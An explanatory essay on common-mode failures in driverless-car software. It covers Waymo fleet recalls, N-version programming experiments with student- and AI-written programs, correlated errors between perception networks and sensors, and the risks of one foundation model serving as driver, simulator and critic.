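Two copies of the same software in a vehicle are supposed to back each other up, but a shared fault can disable both within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. The vehicle therefore needs a channel that can bring it to a minimal risk condition without the faulty function, or a channel that runs different software. Separate teams can write that software, although they sometimes make the same mistakes.

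Because cars in a fleet do not back each other up, giving them all the same software doesn't by itself change the risk on an average trip, but it does change how the failures are distributed. Suppose that 100 vehicles pass each of 100 freeway closures. If human drivers each had an independent 1% chance of entering the closed lane, an average of one vehicle would enter at each site, or about 100 in total. If the vehicles all ran software that misread only one of the 100 closures, there would also be 100 entries, but all at the same site. Passengers face the same average risk in both cases, but the road crew at the misread closure faces 100 cars entering its lane instead of about one.

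Real fleets fall between these extremes, because lane, traffic and light vary from car to car. But the number of cars that can repeat a mistake is growing. Waymo's towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles, and the recall in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a November 2026 recall of 4,488 vehicles across both hardware generations.

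Clustering also affects how much a safety record can prove. In the example, sending 100 cars through one closure shows whether the software can handle that closure, but gives little evidence about the other 99. Mileage from thousands of identical cars is most informative when it covers many different scenes.

Unlike a pair of computers in the same car, a fleet may have enough time between failures for the company to respond. The second collision with the pickup came minutes after the first, and eight days separated the first construction-zone entry in Phoenix from the next five. In that time, a company can warn other vehicles, close a road to them or stop the service. It can also release new software to a few cars first, so that a new defect shows up before every car has it, but none of these measures gives an individual car a better backup.

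### One fix for every vehicle

Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo owns the recalled vehicles, so it can update them without asking customers to bring them to a workshop. The table includes a 2025 recall over vehicles driving past stopped school buses.

| Defect | Vehicles | First event named in the report | Remedy deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
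| School buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Operating restrictions on 20 April 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Waymo took 12 to 23 days to update every affected vehicle once new software was ready. Finding the cause and developing the update usually took longer. In the construction case, 66 days passed between the first event and the start of the update, though Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time. Restrictions need no new driving software, so the company could apply them to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the flood. But they only keep the cars away from the hazard, and the final remedy was still under development in May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

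A large fleet also encounters rare problems sooner. If one vehicle would encounter a dangerous scene once in 1,000 years of driving, a fleet of 4,000 will encounter it about every three months. What engineers learn from the first case can protect all the cars, whereas human drivers have no comparable way to pass on a lesson.

The same distribution system can spread a new defect, as the school-bus recall shows. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The release put the defect into 3,067 vehicles. Waymo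 knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

A fast update does not necessarily solve the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the school-bus update had failed, and most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The freeway problem also came back. Every affected vehicle had the construction-zone update by 29 June, but Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. These events show that the June update did not cover enough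 of the ways a lane can be closed. It may still have corrected the fault it was meant for, because similar behaviour can have different causes in the software.

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rivers reported at the end of November that the company was still working on a remedy.

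## Software written independently to the same requirement

If a second team had written the program in Ariane 5's backup unit, that program might not have made the same faulty conversion. This is the idea behind N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1977. N teams each write a program to the same requirement without talking to one another. The programs run side by side on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer.

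Avizienis called it the "fundamental conjecture" of multi-version programming that separate programming efforts would rarely produce faults that cause similar errors at the same moment. Some engineers relied on this when they proposed testing two versions by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers. There was also a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that pairs of programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the aircraft disconnected the system and could still land, and the railway signals turned red. These designs could tolerate an error in one program but offered no protection if both programs made the same error.

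### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested a strict form of the conjecture, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirement. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a given circle, and returned 241 results.

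The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program. Any difference in the 241 results for an input counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

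Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the million inputs, and the average program failed on about 700.

To test whether the versions failed independently, the researchers used each version's observed failure rate to calculate the probability that no version fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that two or more fail together. If failures were independent, this would happen on about 127 of a million inputs. It happened on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

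Three or more versions also failed together on 704 inputs. If versions with these failure rates failed independently, that would happen less than once in a million inputs. The dependence varied greatly between pairs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia version.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one version. Some of the others were slips, such as a wrong array index that caused 1,297 failures in one version. The shared faults tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input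 only eight times. Other programmers checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 of those inputs too.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990.

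Avizienis mainly objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process". He conjectured that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, against 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also pointed out that the 200 tests only determined whether a program could enter the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing.

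The critics also had a competing result from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages and only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voter compares outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. UCLA had not published the failure rates needed to test whether the programs failed independently. The UCLA requirement was also 64 pages long, compared with six in the 1986 experiment, and it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter could compare the programs at many points. More comparison points help a voter catch errors early, but they leave the teams less freedom to work differently.

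Joseph objected that the experiment counted every case in which a majority of versions failed, whereas a vote gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The distinction matters for a driverless vehicle because if three planners give three different wrong answers, their disagreement reveals a problem, and another channel may be able to stop the car.

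Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included Kelly also rejected independence after testing 20 programs from four universities (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). The critics may still be right that better development reduces the dependence between failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2005 experiment by Cai and colleagues found far fewer coincident failures with better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development process.

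The 1986 result still showed a benefit from voting. A majority of three versions failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once in a million.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown how teams working in complete isolation can write programs whose failures are dependent. The difficulty function θ(x), mentioned earlier in connection with fog, is the proportion of everyone who might write the program whose version would fail on input x.

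Choose two programmers separately and at random. On input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Isolating the teams makes their choices independent, but their programs still face the same hard inputs.

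Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input (θ = 0.1) and never fails on the rest. A single version fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that independence would predict. If one version fails, the other has a 10% chance of failing on the same input, because only hard inputs cause failures.

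Voting can increase the chance of failure on inputs that most programmers would get wrong. If 60% of programmers would err on an input, a majority of three versions will be wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that figure towards 100%. Whether voting helps overall therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from such inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on θ, so their model is better at explaining the dependence than at predicting it for a new program. Testing cannot supply the missing data for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued this for software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and the earlier arithmetic leads to the same conclusion for perception.

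### Making different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from the same population of programmers. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller generalised the model, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting the versions come from different development methods. With methods A and B, each input has two difficulties, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

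The covariance that replaces the variance can be zero or negative. Suppose again that each method makes 1% of inputs hard, with a failure probability of 0.1 on those. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the pair fails once in 10,000 inputs. If only a hundredth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the pair fails once in a million, as it would if the versions were independent. If no input is hard for both, the versions never fail together.

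A second language or supplier therefore helps only so far as it changes which inputs are hard. Almeida and colleagues examined thousands of old programs submitted to a programming-contest site. Pairing a C program with one in the closely related C++ usually helped little more than pairing two in the same language, while pairing C++ with Java or Pascal helped more. In a vehicle, a fixed braking rule applied to raw lidar distances probably differs more from a camera-based neural network than a second such network would, since separately trained networks are also versions and may share training data.

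### When the requirement is wrong

If the requirement itself is wrong, using different languages or methods doesn't help, because every version that follows it correctly will also be wrong. On an input where the requirement is wrong, θ is 1 for every method. If the requirement is wrong for one input in 100,000, a system built from versions that follow it faithfully will fail at least that often, however many versions it has.

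Ariane's backup might have shut down even with different software, because the specification required the shutdown and left out Ariane 5's trajectory. A second team could have avoided the faulty conversion, but only by luck or by questioning the specification. Similarly, if a driving requirement set the limit for safe water depth too high, two separately written planners would both send the car into water that is too deep.

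Knight and Leveson didn't really test whether a flawed shared requirement makes versions fail together. They had rewritten their requirement after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from ambiguities or gaps. Their versions failed together even with a fairly good requirement, and a poor one would presumably have added to the problem. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software research, says people often blame the shared specification, but the blogger knows of no published study of its contribution.

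One remedy is to write the requirement more than once. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which two independent specifications, both in a formal language, were checked mathematically for consistency before programming began. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote them all. Even independent specifications start from an account of what the vehicle should do, and a hazard missing from that account will probably be missing from every specification.

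### Versions written by AI

The cost of writing several versions of a program long limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical fields, but language models now write extra versions cheaply. Most earlier research measured how different the code looks or how often it is correct. Three studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original requirement, using coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and correcting programs. Across 23 models and three programming languages, 48 of 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. The table compares the two experiments; the figures for independent majorities were calculated from the published failure rates.

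| Per million inputs | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-version majority, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
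| Average failures of a three-version majority, observed | about 40 | 131 |

The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but voting helped them less. Voting cut their failures to about a third, compared with an eighteenth for the students' programs. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; the other versions averaged 173 failures. Among the 21 versions that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different agents and languages.

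Most of the shared failures involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a flattened triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a geometry mistake. They also found an ambiguity in how to compare angles at limited precision, which caused failures in a few versions.

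Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a larger study, with 224 contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For the reliability score, a program or a vote counted as a success only if it passed every test for a problem. Averaged across problems, the score was 88% for single programs and 91% for majority votes of five. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all.

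The failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Programs that failed on different tests could still share a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, most of them from the same flawed approach. The most reliable pair of models scored 97%, while its better member scored 98% alone, so money for a second version may sometimes be better spent on improving the first. The study left out the largest models of its time, and its results may not hold for newer ones.

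Pairs of programs with different origins have given the most encouraging results. Almeida and colleagues combined old human-written programs with AI-written ones for three small contest tasks, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. For one task, they compared groups of programs that each failed on average once in 10,000 tests. Pairing two human-written programs made failure 168 times less likely than using a single program, pairing two AI-written ones 3,344 times, and pairing one of each 6,342 times. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been 10,000. Pairs from some other mixed groups for this task failed even less often than independence would predict, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

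The commercial models had little difficulty with nearly all of this task, including the three-quarters of the tests that about 43% of the human-written programs failed. On a second task, with programs that failed once in 100,000 tests, a mixed pair was only 407 times more reliable than a single program. It would have been 100,000 times more reliable if the two programs had failed independently. The models' training data may also have included solutions to these old problems.

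AI models bought from two companies may still share origins. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on common base models. Two teams that use the same coding model to write driving software may likewise get much of their code from one source, even when they have separate contracts, offices and programming languages.

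## Correlated errors in machine-learned perception

A driverless car's perception software consists largely of neural networks, which are trained rather than programmed rule by rule. Developers collect camera images and lidar scans, people or programs label the objects in them, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. To get a second assessment of the scene, a company can train another network instead of hiring another team of programmers, but this helps only if the two networks err on different inputs.

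### Why separately trained networks err on the same inputs

The most obvious shared cause is data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurance industry, warn that companies working on the same problem may train on the same public datasets. Collecting data separately is only a partial remedy, because the datasets can still lack the same rare cases. If two fleets record similar cities for a year, both will record millions of cars and hardly any overturned trailers, so both networks will have few examples of such trailers to learn from.

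Two companies can also share labelling rules. Suppose both tell their labellers to skip pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars. Their networks will both learn to ignore these pedestrians. If the test labels follow the same rule, the tests won't count these misses as errors, and the measured correlation between the networks' errors will be too low.

Many networks also start from a pretrained backbone, a large network already trained on general images, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on a smaller set of driving data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows how sharing a backbone makes joint failure more likely. Let q be the probability that a network built on a given backbone fails on a given input. If k networks each have their own randomly chosen backbone, they all fail with probability (E[q])ᵏ, where E is the average over backbones. If they share one,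 the probability is E[qᵏ], which is at least as large. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programmers, with variation between backbones in place of variation between inputs.

Suppose that one backbone in ten handles wheelchairs badly, and that networks built on such a backbone miss a wheelchair user half the time, while other networks never do. Two networks with separate backbones both miss the person with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. If they share a backbone, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't remove a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

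There is less evidence than theory on how much backbones matter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks on four small image collections and found that a backbone with a low error rate on one collection tended to have a low rate on the others. This doesn't show that two networks fail on the same images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared errors question by question for 17 models that answer questions about images. The average error correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, so most of the dependence remained when the family changed.

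Some inputs are also inherently ambiguous. A distant pedestrian may cover so few pixels that no network could tell the person from a post. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) found an example outside driving, in images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Ten very different models all misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes with easily confused spectra. When the researchers retrained the models from other random starting points, every model misclassified 1,156 of those pixels in every run. Another network would probably not help with such pixels, though another kind of sensor might.

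Difficult scenes seem to account for much of the correlation between object detectors' errors. *HiBug2* (2025) grouped test images by shared attributes and identified the tenth of the groups on which each of four detectors performed worst. These groups overlapped by 86% on average. The overlap was 31% for three networks that only had to classify whole images.

### What separate training achieves

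Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much each kind of separation lowers the correlation, using two small academic tasks. One was reading handwritten letters, and the other was sorting tiny colour pictures into ten classes of animals and machines. For each pair of networks, they varied whether the two shared training data, architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method of setting the initial random numbers. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

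| | Same training data | Separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: error correlation | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Letters: average error of one network | 9% | 10% |
| Letters: both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Pictures: error correlation | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Pictures: average error of one network | 28% | 34% |
| Pictures: both networks wrong | 23% | 26% |

The joint-error rows were calculated by applying the earlier correlation formula to the published averages. Training on separate data lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate, so the pairs failed together about as often on letters and slightly more often on pictures. Every network had the same amount of training data, and the study does not explain the loss of accuracy.

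Changing the architecture or the initialisation shifted the correlation by no more than 0.01. This was a weak test because the alternative architecture only added one layer of the same type, and the two initialisation methods were close variants. Li and colleagues compared methods that differed more, using the same image dataset. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks.

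Gottschalk and colleagues found the strongest correlation where the networks were most confident, for both letters and pictures. When the networks had separate data, architectures and initialisations, the correlation fell from 1.0 in the most confident of eight equal groups of letters to 0.27 in the least confident. Sorting the letters by confidence probably accounts for part of this, because two networks that are both very confident have usually given the same answer and so are right or wrong together.

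The researchers then tried to remove the dependence through training. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, they penalized the other for assigning a high probability to the same answer. With a moderate penalty, two letter-reading networks reached a correlation of about 0.5, and the accuracy of their combined answer rose by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident group but stayed at about 1 in the most confident groups. The heaviest penalty brought the overall correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

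With five networks, a heavy penalty lowered the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.43. One network kept its accuracy of 91%, while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%. At least three of the five were right on 64% of the letters, down from 92% for networks trained in the ordinary way. If five networks were each 91% accurate and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made it negative but improved the group's results less than the original penalty had.

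Giving the networks different inputs worked better than training them differently. To imitate different sensors, the researchers gave each of five networks a flat picture of a three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation was only 0.24 without a penalty, and adding one didn't improve the results. Combining the outputs raised accuracy from 70% with one network to 89% with five. For the five letter-reading networks, which all received the same image, it rose only from 91% to 92%.

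Even so, all five digit networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits. Independent networks with the same individual accuracies, 70% to 82%, would all have been wrong on about 0.1%. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that correlations like these could reduce the testing burden by a factor of ten at most.

The networks were all small, with error rates far too high for road use, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Differences in viewing angle are also a poor substitute for the physical differences between a camera and a lidar. The experiments are good evidence that separate training doesn't guarantee independence, but they can't provide a value of ρ for a car.

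### Measurements on driving scenes

*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) points out that standard accuracy scores don't show whether two detectors miss the same objects. To find out, a tester has to count how many labelled objects both detectors found, how many only one found and how many neither found.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) did this for a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

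| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

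These correlations are lower than those between networks that received the same image, which supports using different sensors. The dependence is also weakest close to the car, where a miss leaves the least time to react. Even within 10 metres, however, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, compared with 16% of all objects.

The high miss rates come from research detectors judged one frame at a time against labels that include partly hidden objects, so they don't mean that a robotaxi overlooks a third of its surroundings. A parked van can hide a cyclist from both sensors, since they sit on the same vehicle. A moving car often gets a better view a moment later, and a system that tracks objects over time can use that view.

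The share of objects that both detectors missed also varied by type, at 23% for cars, 37% for pedestrians and 46% for bicycles. Better detectors reduced these joint misses, but the camera still had a relative advantage with small objects such as pedestrians. The study didn't examine weather or lighting, and it counted only missed objects, not false alarms.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how many errors object detectors have in common in simulated driving. A single detector erred on 19.4% of the objects in an average image, counting both misses and false alarms. When a detector of another design processed the same image, the errors common to both were 9.6%, and with five designs the errors common to all were 4.4%. With one design running on five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart, the common errors were 9.7%. A second design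 therefore reduced common errors about as much as four more cameras did, although the study put the extra cameras at a disadvantage by judging them only on objects visible from the central one.

Shared errors ranged from 7.1% to 15.8% across the 21 possible pairs of seven detectors. Pairs from the same product family, YOLO, were near the top of that range. But the worst pair combined a YOLO model with SSD, a detector with a different architecture, so using different architectures does not guarantee that two detectors will share few errors.

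The 4.4% figure also assumes that the system always picks whichever of the five detectors is right. With actual voting rules, the best of these groups, which had four detectors, achieved a detection score of 0.609 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector.

Object detectors sometimes have different blind spots. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted artificial objects into street photographs and tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. The locations of missed objects varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. A second model could therefore detect some of the objects that the first misses, though the study's maps of missed areas don't measure how strongly the models' misses are correlated.

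### Missing an object and misjudging it

A car can fail to detect an object, or it can detect the object but misjudge what it is or what it will do. Extra sensors help mainly with missed objects. Lidar can register a dark obstacle that a camera image hardly shows, but it can't measure whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Two of Waymo's recalls involved misjudgement. The cars that hit the towed pickup had mispredicted its motion, and the car on the flooded road had detected the water before driving in.

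*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on unfamiliar situations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It used 100 pairs of short routes, with one route in each pair containing a familiar situation and the other changing only one feature, such as the type of obstacle. The results below use a combined driving score from 0 to 100.

One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, so it can't miss an object the way a sensor can. Its score still fell from 86.4 on the familiar routes to 64.8 on the changed ones, below the 67.5 scored by TransFuser++, which had to find the objects with a camera and lidar. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0, apparently because it had learned to go around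 cones rather than whatever blocks the lane.

Other models failed in the same situations. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four strongest models scored between 11 and 23. All four scored zero when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall had a photograph of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall either, even though it had lidar, which a printed photograph doesn't fool. In another test, its lidar data clearly showed an obstacle, but the network detected no obstacle there. When the road was fully blocked, it correctly identified a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed.

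A rule-based planner given the true object positions scored 94.6 on the changed routes. The researchers had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so the score mainly shows that the routes were solvable. The learned models had all trained on the same simulator's limited set of situations, so they likely learned some of the same shortcuts. The study reports scores by scenario type but not whether two models failed on the same route, so it doesn't show how correlated their errors were.

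*Challenger* (2025) found two kinds of misjudgement in crashes where another vehicle drove aggressively. The driving model either mispredicted the other vehicle's path, or predicted it reasonably accurately but still planned an unsafe path of its own. Both patterns appeared in each of the two models whose failures the researchers reviewed, and a third sensor would have done little to prevent either.

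### Where the sensor data come together

In early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors and produces one list of objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and a later step merges their lists. Many recent designs are in between. Separate networks turn the camera and lidar data into two overhead maps of the scene, and a shared network combines the maps and identifies the objects.

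A single network that fuses sensor data is one channel, however many sensors feed it. The lidar may return a clear outline of an obstacle, but if the shared part of the network has not learned to recognise the obstacle, it won't appear in the output. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that a developer can't test the sensors of an early-fusion design separately and multiply their failure probabilities, because there is only one network to test.

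Developers use networks that fuse camera and lidar data because they are more accurate. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the lidar detector scored 65.5 on a 100-point scale, and a form of late fusion raised that to 66.7. Four networks that fused the data earlier scored between 67.3 and 72.1. A fusing network can detect an object from a faint outline in the image and a few lidar points, even when neither would be enough alone. Late fusion can't combine this evidence if each network discards its weak evidence before the merge.

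Developers can also train a fusion network to tolerate losing a sensor. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) withheld the lidar data in a quarter of the training examples and the camera data in another quarter, so the network learned to work with either. This protects against a failed sensor but not against a mistake in the network. Faulty data can also get through fusion. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that when bad conditions coincide with sensor wear or misalignment, the result can resemble ordinary clutter, and fusion may accept it as a real object.

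With late fusion, the number of channels depends on the rule for merging detections. Two sensors provide two channels for detecting an obstacle only if a detection from either one is enough to make the car brake. Whatever the rule, the merged list of detections usually goes to a single prediction and planning system. A car can therefore have three channels for detecting a cyclist but only one for predicting whether the cyclist will turn.

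### One foundation model for the driver, the simulator and the critic

The same question applies to the tools that check a driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three products built on one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates virtual traffic for training and testing, and the Critic reviews driving and flags mistakes.

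Waymo's foundation model has two parts that process sensor data. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, uses camera data to interpret rare situations such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Waymo adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each of the three products, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's results with less computation, so the student can also reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

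An error in the foundation model could reach the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. Suppose the model treats a horse-drawn cart as a parked van. The Driver would predict that the cart will stay still. If the Simulator used the same model to generate a cart, that cart might also stay still, and the Driver would pass the test. The Critic might then review a real drive past a cart and flag no problem.

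Waymo's process could also reinforce such an error. The Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better behaviour as new training data, and the Simulator and the Critic check the result before the company's safety review. A mistake that the Critic doesn't flag may never enter this loop. Waymo also labels retraining data automatically, so a labelling program that makes the same mistake could put it into the next set of labels.

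Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a large collection of specialised modules becomes unmaintainable, and that fewer, larger models make better use of its data. A more accurate foundation model should improve the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic together. However, Waymo rejects the more extreme design in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

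Waymo's main safeguard inside the car is a separate validation layer, also based on AI, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This should catch many planning errors, such as a path that crosses the predicted position of another car. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to its 2025 description, the foundation model's decoder produces signals for validating the path, so the layer may not be fully independent of perception. If it relies on the decoder to know what is in the scene, it can check that the car keeps clear of the objects the decoder reports, but not whether the decoder missed any.

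Waymo says the Critic is supposed to keep the Driver from "grading its own homework". The Critic can still do this despite sharing a foundation model with the Driver, because it has had its own training for a different task and reviews recorded drives, which show what happened after each decision. If the cart pulled out and the car braked hard, the recording would contain evidence of a mistake even if the foundation model had misread the cart. The Critic is more likely to miss mistakes with no visible consequence, such as passing too close to something that happened not to move.

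Waymo also uses information from outside the model, including rider feedback, reports from local communities and expert judgement. The outside check on the Simulator is a comparison with real driving. Waymo (2026) presents its newest generative simulator as one of three pillars of its safety approach. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, head of the competitor Waabi, said that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it for driving tests. Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% from paired real and simulated drives, while Waymo cites internal benchmarks. A high average score could still hide large errors in the rare scenes that a simulator most needs to get right.

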